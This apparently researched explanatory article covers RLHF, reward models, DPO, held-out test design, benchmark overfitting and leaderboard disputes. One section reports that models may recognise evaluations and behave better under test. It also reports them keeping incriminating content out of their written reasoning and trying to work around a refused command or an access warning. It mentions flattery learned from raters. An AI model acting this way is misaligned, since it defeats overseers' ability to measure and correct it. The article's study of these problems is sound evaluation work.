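# Testing language models on held-out prompts and refining them with repeated human feedback

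## Training a language model on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Developers show people pairs of answers, fit a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. They then test the language model on held-out prompts, which they kept out of training. Often they also ask people to compare the new answers and use those comparisons for another round of training. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

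Developers need people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but not much use as an assistant. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such a model, asked for the capital of France, may continue with more questions about capitals. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because the model has learned the statistics of text while the user wants something done. The paper gives humor as an example of something users want that is hard to define. A person who can't specify what makes a joke funny can still pick the funnier of two jokes.

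### One post and two summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built an early version of the full pipeline at OpenAI, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first date ever, cycling to the beach the next day with a girl he met at a festival.

The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained a pretrained model to reproduce the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They filtered the collection down to 123,169 posts and held out about 5% for validation. The model learns to summarize this way, but it copies bad examples along with good ones. The beach poster, for example, says he had a girlfriend for three years and never went on a date, but his own summary muddles this into a first date "after 3 years in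 a relationship". Supervised training does not mark this summary as worse than a clear one. Stiennon and colleagues also point out that the training objective does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms.

The model at this stage is the starting policy. A policy is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers, so sampling from it twice usually produces two different summaries. The team drew its pairs from the current policy, the starting policy, the Reddit users' own summaries and various baseline models. A rater, the person who compares answers, might see summaries like these two of the beach post. In the supervised model's summary, the writer has a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. A model already trained with RLHF produced a slightly longer summary, which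 adds that this is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited.

Suppose the rater picks the second. The post, the two summaries and the choice make one preference comparison, and the team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. A comparison doesn't record why the rater made the choice. This rater may have valued the detail about it being a first date, or may just like longer summaries. Raters also disagree. On a subset of the comparisons, they matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and the researchers matched each other 73% of the time.

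Whether a rater can be wrong depends on what the developers hired the rater to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for, so the developers can overrule them at will. They may supply evidence about some fact, including facts about what a community finds acceptable. Or they may hold some authority as representatives of the public, so their choice partly settles what the model ought to do. Coyne complains that developers rarely state which role they have in mind. The summarization project is close to the first role, since the researchers defined quality by their own judgment and trained the raters to agree with them.

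### From choices to a score

A reward model turns these scattered choices into a score for any answer, including answers no rater has seen. Stiennon and colleagues started from the supervised model and added a layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. To connect scores with choices they used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

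P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%; a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0.

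Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

If the reward model scores the rater's choice 1 point above the other response, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the choice 1 point below, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the gap is nearly three times as strong. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns whatever features of the text go along with being chosen.

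The formula that turns comparisons into scores assumes that every answer has a place on one scale, so it cannot fit raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats a 73–27 split the same way whether each rater is unsure or a firm minority prefers the other answer. The scores are least reliable where there are few comparisons. Chaudhari and colleagues describe how limited feedback leads a reward model to assign inaccurate values to inputs it did not see in training.

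### Reinforcement learning on the score

Once they have a reward model, the developers can train for a while without raters. The policy samples a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optization (PPO), which keeps each update small. The score applies to the whole summary, so the algorithm has to determine which tokens contributed to it. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used on the order of 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

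The policy does not maximize the score alone. The full reward for an answer is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a summary that the policy now writes ten times as often as it did at the start. The logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the summary loses 0.23 points of reward, and the change pays only if the reward model gives back more than that. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log-ratio is the KL divergence, a measure in nats (units of the natural logarithm) of how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point.

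Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. They also use it to keep the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because its scores are more reliable for such answers.

A bit of algebra shows how much depends on β. The policy that maximizes the average of R has an exact form, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

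with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. It follows that a one-point lead multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, which is just the odds of a 73–27 split among raters. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. A moderate majority becomes near-certainty, and if the one-point lead was the reward model's mistake, the policy adopts the mistake with the same conviction. Training past the point where a higher reward means better answers goes by the name of overoptimization.

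### Direct preference optimization

The same algebra makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Direct preference optimization (DPO), posted in May 2023, rearranges the last equation to express the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that term, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of their rewards. Developers can then compute the loss directly from the comparisons: −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and both probabilities are conditional on the prompt. Training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, measured relative to the starting policy. DPO needs much less compute and is easier to get working because it runs no scoring model and, in the basic version, does no sampling during training.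 However, the policy learns from a fixed set of answers, many of which another model may have written. Training can also lower the probability of both answers as long as the rejected one falls further, and researchers don't fully understand which other outputs become more likely as a result. Lambert reads the comparative studies as putting DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, though he thinks the data usually matters more than the algorithm. DPO doesn't protect against bad comparisons, because the policy itself now serves as the reward model.

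### Other sources of reward in 2026

Coyne still calls RLHF the dominant way of fitting models to human preferences, but preferences now supply only part of the training signal. Lambert describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", the stage after a model's initial training on text. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with answers a program could check. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied more heavily on checkable problems. Its developers ran large-scale reinforcement learning on them and added preference reward models near the end to refine the model's general behavior.

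Rewards from checkable answers suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare the result with a known solution or run the tests. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), such rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check, while preference reward models apply almost anywhere but are opaque and need human comparisons. No program can check the beach summary, except perhaps for its length.

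For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its ten criteria include naming exactly five artifacts, choosing each from a different culture and period, and using language that stimulates curiosity. An LLM judge, a language model standing in for a human rater, assesses each criterion, and the training program combines the results into one reward. The first of those criteria is close to a checkable fact, but the last is still a matter of taste even when written into a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable domains but make it depend heavily on the quality of the judge. It is hard to tell how rubrics compare with preferences as a training signal in expert fields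 because, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers have lacked data in which the same experts supply both on the same tasks.

AI feedback keeps the same training pipeline but replaces the human rater with a language model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents it as a way around the difficulty of scaling up human labeling, and it is also much cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a strong model's judgment costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. This somewhat understates human bias, since he also lists biases that raters pass on to models, such as a preference for flattery. Still, the difference matters for testing, because collecting more comparisons averages out noise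 but does not reduce a bias that all of them share.

### From testing back to training

After training the policy, the developers sample its answers to held-out prompts and evaluate them with the reward model, an LLM judge, a group of raters or a check against known facts. They often summarize the results as a win rate, the share of test prompts on which one model's answer is judged better than another's.

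The answers can then go back into training. In Stiennon and colleagues' method, raters compare samples that include some from the latest policy, then developers retrain the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and train the policy against the new scores. One pass through this cycle is a feedback round. Comparisons between the current policy's own answers are called on-policy data. They are especially useful because training pushes the policy toward kinds of answers that the old comparisons never covered, and new comparisons let raters judge what it writes now. Developers still have to choose which prompts to send out, how many comparisons to buy and where to restart training.

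Suppose, though, that the raters of the beach post and thousands like it favored longer summaries regardless of content. The reward model would learn to give longer summaries higher scores, and the policy would learn to write them. On posts that neither has seen, the policy would still write long summaries and the reward model would still score them highly. This test would correctly show that the policy's training carries over to new posts, but it couldn't show that the reward was wrong, because the test scores would contain the same error as the training signal. New raters with the same preference would miss the error too, while a rater who checked each summary against the post might catch it. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that the people who evaluate a model may differ from those whose choices trained its reward model, in which case the policy faces one reward in training and another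 in the test. That difference can help a developer find errors in the reward.

The loop raises three questions. What can and can't we conclude about a policy from a good result on unseen prompts? Does another round of feedback improve the reward model and the policy, and who judges whether it does? What are the consequences of evaluating the training with the same signal that trained the model, or with one that has the same errors?

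## What it means for a test to be held out

Testing on held-out prompts assumes that a policy that does well on prompts it never trained on should do about as well on others like them. This inference requires more than keeping the test prompts out of the training data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, state the condition as independence. If a trained model does not depend on the test data in any way, its score on those data is a valid estimate of its accuracy on the population they came from. Independence here means that the developers would have ended up with the same policy if they had drawn different test prompts from the same source.

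When developers call a test held out, they may have kept apart any of at least five things, and each supports a different conclusion.

| What the developers keep apart | What a good result can then show |
|---|---|
| The prompt | The policy has not just learned answers to particular prompts |
| The user who wrote it | The gains reach people whose habits and templates were not in the training data |
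| The rater | Approval is not confined to the individuals who supplied the training comparisons |
| The kind of task | The training carries over to other work |
| The developers' own decisions | The score is not just the luck of whichever version happened to suit the test |

A test can meet all five conditions and still miss an error in the reward, as in the earlier example of raters who favor long summaries.

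### Hard cases

Suppose a training prompt asks for a summary of an article "for a second-grade student", and in a test prompt a parent writes that a second grader wants to know what the same article means. The prompts share no opening words, so a filter for copied text lets both through, but a policy that has learned a good answer to one has practically learned the other. People do keep asking the same things, so near-duplicates make the score too high only if they are more common in the test than they will be in use.

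*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, although its developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, fine-tuning on reworded questions raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. Training on duplicates also raised accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark, so the models had learned more than specific answers, but had not become better at reasoning in general. With MBPP, a set of programming problems, the gains extended to a second programming benchmark. All these questions have fixed answers, so the 22-point gain is not an estimate for preference tests, but the same kind of control would be useful there. If a policy improves on the test prompts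 but not on a comparable set from elsewhere, it has probably learned the test's style.

A new prompt from a known user raises a similar problem. A company may send a model the same instruction hundreds of times, each with a different customer's message attached, and the model can learn the instruction. New prompts from that company are the right test if the developer wants to know how well the model will serve it next month, but a claim about new companies requires prompts from companies that were not in the training data. Many prompts from one template also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts, because the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

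The least obvious case is a prompt that developers used in reinforcement learning but never sent to raters. It is held out for the reward model, which did not train on it, but it counts as training data in any test of the policy. The policy generated answers to the prompt and shifted toward whatever scored well, so it may have learned an answer that exploits a mistake the reward model makes on that prompt and few others. Collecting new human judgments doesn't fix this, because the policy has still trained on the prompt.

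A reward model has to judge new answers as well as new prompts, because training changes the policy's answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on data like its training data and on the optimized policy's answers. Held-out comparisons between older models' answers don't measure that gap.

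### How InstructGPT's developers split their prompts

InstructGPT is a useful historical example because its developers dealt with several of these problems deliberately. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, worked mainly with prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 per user. They then assigned whole users to the training, validation or test set, so that nobody's prompts appeared in more than one. (The main text describes the split as by user and the appendix as by organization, which is stricter if colleagues share templates.)

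Their figures show why the number of users matters. The reward model's validation set had 14,399 customer prompts, at an average of about 28 per customer, so they came from only about 515 customers. The final test set had just 3,196 prompts, but at an average of 1.8 per customer they came from nearly 1,800 customers, more than three times as many.

Matching prompts by their opening words misses paraphrases and templates whose variable part comes first. All the customers were Playground users, about 96% of the prompts were in English, and the team left out prompts from companies' finished products. Ouyang and colleagues also worried that prompts written for early InstructGPT models would put the older GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran a second test on prompts that people had sent to GPT-3, which look less like instructions. The results changed little, although the main InstructGPT variant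 did slightly worse at larger sizes.

They also used their validation prompts to choose the final supervised model, based on its reward-model score on those prompts. To give GPT-3 a fair chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get it to follow instructions, and the team chose the text that earned GPT-3 the highest reward-model score on validation prompts. Choices like these keep the validation prompts out of the training data but let them influence what the developers build, so a project also needs a separate test set.

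### New raters

About 40 contractors supplied InstructGPT's training comparisons and did the main evaluations. As a check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who produced no training data. The new raters came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors.

A second experiment tested reward models on raters whose choices they hadn't been trained on. The researchers divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. They repeated this for each group, with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters seen in training. Since guessing gives 50%, they kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance, so most of what they learned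 was common to the raters. There wasn't much room to do better, because two training raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

However, every rater in the five groups had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, which pushed them toward a common standard. The experiment measures how preferences carry over between individuals in one workforce, and provides little evidence about other populations. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an average can also hide a group for whom the reward model fails. A reward model that is right 75% of the time for 90% of raters and 40% of the time for the rest still has an accuracy of 71.5%, which would look acceptable in InstructGPT's results.

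More recent work suggests that reward models perform poorly when people want different things. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on sets of candidate answers. For each set, they wrote prompts describing situations that exactly one candidate suited, and added two paraphrases of every prompt. The best reward model picked the right answer 49.27% of the time, even though the prompts made the preference clear. The models seem to score answers by a general standard of quality even when the prompt calls for something else.

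### New kinds of task

In an early transfer test, Stiennon and colleagues took the summarizers described in the previous section, which were trained on Reddit posts, and had them summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy scored almost as high as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although the policy's summaries were about half as long. It also clearly beat models that had only supervised training on Reddit. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched raters' preferences on 66.5% of news comparisons, close to the 66.9% agreement between raters, while the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model matched them on 62.4%.

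This is good evidence of transfer, but the reference summaries for the news articles are a weak standard. The raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, so a policy can come close to the references in quality without being especially good.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, using Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. An LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, compared each summary with the human-written reference. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned only on Reddit data. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

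| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the difference between the Reddit and news columns, which is almost 32 points for DPO and less than 4 for GRPO. They conclude that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed set of answers, over-specialize. The news results suggest a milder problem, since preference training on Reddit raised the win rate on news by 22 to 24 points with all three algorithms. DPO has the largest gap mainly because it did so well on Reddit. PPO did better on news than on Reddit partly because it got worse on Reddit, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The two columns also use different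 references, since the judge compared each summary with one from the same source. Even the model with no fine-tuning did 29 points worse on news.

Data from the new kind of task still helps a lot. In another experiment, a larger model wrote summaries, and DPO trained the smaller model to prefer them to the originals. The win rate on news was 62.9% when those summaries were of Reddit posts and 78.5% when they were of news articles. The larger model was the same in both cases, so most of the improvement came from using news prompts. However, roughly a tenth of the resulting summaries followed one template, beginning "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human references. The win rate did not reflect this flaw.

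Some apparent transfer depends on the judge. Models trained on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers seemed to do just as well on cooking questions. One model answered a question about why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey by explaining at length how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalize answers whose style didn't fit the forum, models trained only on engineering data lost 3 to 4 points. On safety, supervised training on cybercrime prompts barely improved responses to prompts about either violence or cybercrime, so there was little improvement to transfer.

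### How a test set wears out

A test set can stay out of the training data and still lose its value if developers keep using it to make decisions. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the policy from different points in training, and compares each with the old model on the same 500 held-out prompts. Suppose also that every checkpoint is exactly as good as the old model, so its true win rate is 50%. The measured win rate of any one checkpoint varies around 50% with a standard error of

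√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winning checkpoint therefore scores about 54%. A developer looking only at that checkpoint would calculate about a 3% chance of scoring that high by luck. On 500 fresh prompts, the same checkpoint would average 50%.

Adding candidates makes the inflation worse, but only slowly, and with 100 checkpoints the winner scores about 55.6%. Adding prompts reduces it faster, and with 2,000 prompts the best of 20 checkpoints scores about 52%. Real checkpoints from one training run also give similar answers, so the chance errors in their scores are correlated. A correlation of ρ shrinks the inflation by a factor of √(1 − ρ), which halves it at ρ = 0.75. Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer is still sensible,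 but the developer shouldn't report the score used to pick it. A second set of prompts, unused until the choice is final, gives an unbiased score.

Correcting for 20 candidates is easy if the developer listed them in advance. It is much harder when each result influences what the developer tries next, because the list of candidates then depends on the test data. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an experiment on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes, and labeled each example by a coin flip, so no method can predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. Their imaginary analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then added up 500 of these attributes, each with the sign of its correlation,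 and predicted the label from the total. These predictions were over 63% accurate on the holdout set.

The extra 13 points come from luck. About one attribute in 20 passes both checks by chance, so about 500 of the 10,000 survive. Each has an average correlation of only 0.015 with the holdout labels. Across 500 attributes, this shifts the total by about 7.6 toward the correct label. The total has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4, so the shift is about a third of a standard deviation, enough to get 63% of the holdout labels right. A developer who tries hundreds of small changes to the data or the training settings, and keeps whatever raises the win rate on the same prompts, selects for lucky results in the same way.

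Dwork and colleagues' remedy limits what the analyst can learn about the holdout set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, takes a question such as "how accurate is this classifier?" and computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. It returns only the training-set answer unless the two differ by more than a threshold plus some random noise. In that case, it returns the holdout answer with further noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the noise experiment, with a threshold of 0.04, the analyst's estimate was accurate to within about 0.04. When the researchers added 20 attributes that did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

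The guarantee is strong in theory. To answer m questions to within an error of τ, while catching up to B cases of overfitting, the holdout set needs a size that grows roughly as

ln(m) × √B / τ².

The number of questions can thus grow exponentially with the size of the set, provided that few of them involve overfitting. But the required set size includes a factor of 1/τ², which is 625 for an error τ of 0.04, multiplied by other terms and a sizeable constant. A test with 500 prompts and human raters is therefore too small for the guarantee, which is better suited to automated tests with very large prompt sets. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires even in their own experiment.

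Writing or choosing test prompts to make one model fail can also skew its comparison with other models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, uses prompts that attacker models wrote to make earlier GPT models give harmful help. Earlier models did worse than Astra on them, which OpenAI says was to be expected, and the comparison partly reflects how the prompts were chosen. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacker that had not generated any training data, a separation similar to splitting by user. Ouyang and colleagues had also faced the problem of skewed prompts with TruthfulQA, which included some questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. They also reported results on the remaining questions, where InstructGPT's advantage was a couple of points smaller.

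### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing weakens Chatbot Arena as a held-out test, even though the public leaderboard's daily supply of new prompts should protect it from the effects of repeated testing. Anyone can submit a prompt and vote between two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers analyzed about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants at once and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the same period.

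To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The researchers also simulated how much a company gains by picking its best variant, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

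LMArena, which runs the site, disputes most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Its own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, a win rate of less than 52%, and it says the gain fades as new votes come in. It notes that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap. It also says that any provider may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

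The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its highest score benefits from that noise. They do help estimate the size of the effect. If the margins of about 20 points either way are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would shrink that error, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is believable for a heavily tested model. A gain of 100 points is believable only if the variants really differ in quality, in which case much of the gain is real. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

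LMArena promised that if a provider has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the site will mark the chosen model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes after its release. This amounts to choosing the model on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

The other dispute is over training on the site's own data. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting very similar prompts. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. With no Arena data, the model beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. With 30% Arena data it won on 42.7%, and with 70% it won on 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an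 LLM judge and does not represent the live site. In an earlier statement reported by The Decoder, it said it is good if such data helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

That is partly fair. Preference training is meant to learn what a group of users wants, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor check on whether the model now writes better answers for everyone else. But the Arena's users don't represent all users. According to Singh and colleagues, they lean toward developers, and a released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. This month's Arena prompts are new to a model trained on last month's, but they are similar in kind. A high score shows that the model will do well on the Arena, but it is weaker evidence that the model will do well for other users.

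### Models that recognize a test

Using test results to predict how a policy will behave with real users also assumes that it responds to test prompts as it would to similar prompts from them. If the policy can tell the two apart, it may respond differently, even when the developers have kept everything in the table above separate.

Suppose a policy recognizes 40% of test prompts as tests and never misbehaves on those, but misbehaves on 10% of the others. Its measured failure rate is 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 10% = 6%. In real use, where the policy seldom identifies a prompt as a test, the rate would be close to 10%. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would only make the 6% estimate more precise. Recognizing a test does not always change the policy's behavior, but a developer who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether it did.

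Forkast, a news site, reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at high effort. OpenAI separately tracks metagaming, which is written reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Such counts can miss cases because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

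OpenAI built some of its tests of Astra after training had ended, so they could not have influenced the training. In one, a second model refused to let the model run a command. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another, the model ran into an access warning, which Sol tried to work around in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra therefore improved on Sol in situations it had not trained on, but a model can still recognize a new test as a test. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a note that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

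Recognition could explain Astra's clean record on the refused command only if Astra recognized nearly every test in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. The 41% rate in Apollo's samples neither shows this nor rules it out, since the situations most likely to prompt misbehavior may also be the most obviously artificial. Testing on real work can reduce the problem, because real tasks should contain fewer signs of a test than invented scenarios do. OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and on a matched set it found about 53% fewer cases of more serious misbehavior than with Sol. The company cautions that outside users' work may differ.

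## Measuring preference on unseen prompts

The most direct way to test a policy on held-out prompts is to show people its answers next to another model's and count how often they prefer the policy's. The resulting win rate is easier to compute than to interpret, because it depends on the other model, on chance, and on what the raters respond to, which may be length as much as quality.

### Running a comparison

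The developers draw prompts at random from the held-out set, since results from only the interesting ones wouldn't describe the whole set. Each model answers each prompt once. If one model answered ten times and only its best answer counted, the test would also measure how well that answer was selected. In their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues had every model write the most probable next token at each step, because this produced better summaries than more random sampling.

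Next, the developers hide the models' names and randomize which answer appears on the left. Suppose raters pick the left answer 55% of the time when the two are equally good. A model whose answers always appeared on the left would then win 55% of comparisons against an equally good model. Random placement puts each model's answers on the left about half the time, so this bias averages out.

Some groups of raters don't favor the first answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous models, and found that the first model won 49.94% of the time. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, found a preference for the left answer when it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. It also found an advantage for models from the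 same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena has corrected for both in its ratings since May 2026.

Stiennon and colleagues asked raters choosing between summaries to read each one before the original post and write down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they compared outputs for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Raters' standards may also drift over a long project, so Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and the Reddit users' own in most batches. The raters' preference stayed roughly constant.

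If raters prefer the new model on 550 of 1,000 prompts, its win rate is 55%. The win rate measures how often the model was better, but not by how much. A model that is slightly better on 55% of prompts and far worse on the rest gets the same score as one that is much better on 55% and slightly worse on the rest. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also had raters mark specific faults. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

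### Baselines and ties

In InstructGPT's best-known result, from 2022, raters preferred its 175-billion-parameter version to the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it was trained only to continue text. When the researchers began GPT-3's prompts with text that helped it follow instructions, raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points).

The team used their 175-billion-parameter supervised model as the baseline for most comparisons because it performed near the middle of the range. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why that helps. Two models whose strengths are half a point below and half a point above the baseline's would win 38% and 62% of comparisons with it, a difference of 24 percentage points. Against a much weaker baseline, 3 and 4 points below them, they would win 95% and 98%, and the same difference in strength would be hard to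 detect.

Comparing two models with the same baseline also gives a rough estimate of how often one would beat the other, though the estimate can be well off. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. Against the supervised baseline, InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons and the FLAN model won 29.8%. Under Bradley-Terry, these rates imply that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time. In a direct comparison it won 78%, give or take 4 points. Random mistakes by raters may explain part of the difference, since they pull lopsided results toward 50% more than close ones. InstructGPT's lead may also vary between prompts in ways that a single strength score for each model can't represent.

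Developers must also decide how to count ties. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard where users can choose "both good" or "both bad", and either counts as half a win for each model. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, leaves draws out of the win rate. The choice matters little when ties are rare. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. Participants declared a tie in 10% of judgments about the overall winner, but in 65% of judgments about trust, ethics and safety. Suppose one model wins 20 of 100 comparisons, loses 15 and ties 65. Its win rate is 57% if ties are left out and 52.5% if each counts as half a win.

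### Ratings for many models

A leaderboard with 116 models has 6,670 possible pairs, too many to report one by one. The usual solution is to fit a Bradley-Terry strength β to each model. The formula is the one that turns comparisons into reward-model scores, except that β belongs to a model and not to a single answer. Leaderboards then convert strengths to a scale borrowed from chess, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo:

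rating = 1000 + 400β / ln 10.

The 1,000 is arbitrary, because only the gap between two models' ratings predicts the result of comparing them. Zilinskas and colleagues set the average model's rating to 1,000, while Scale AI gives that rating to Llama 4 Maverick.

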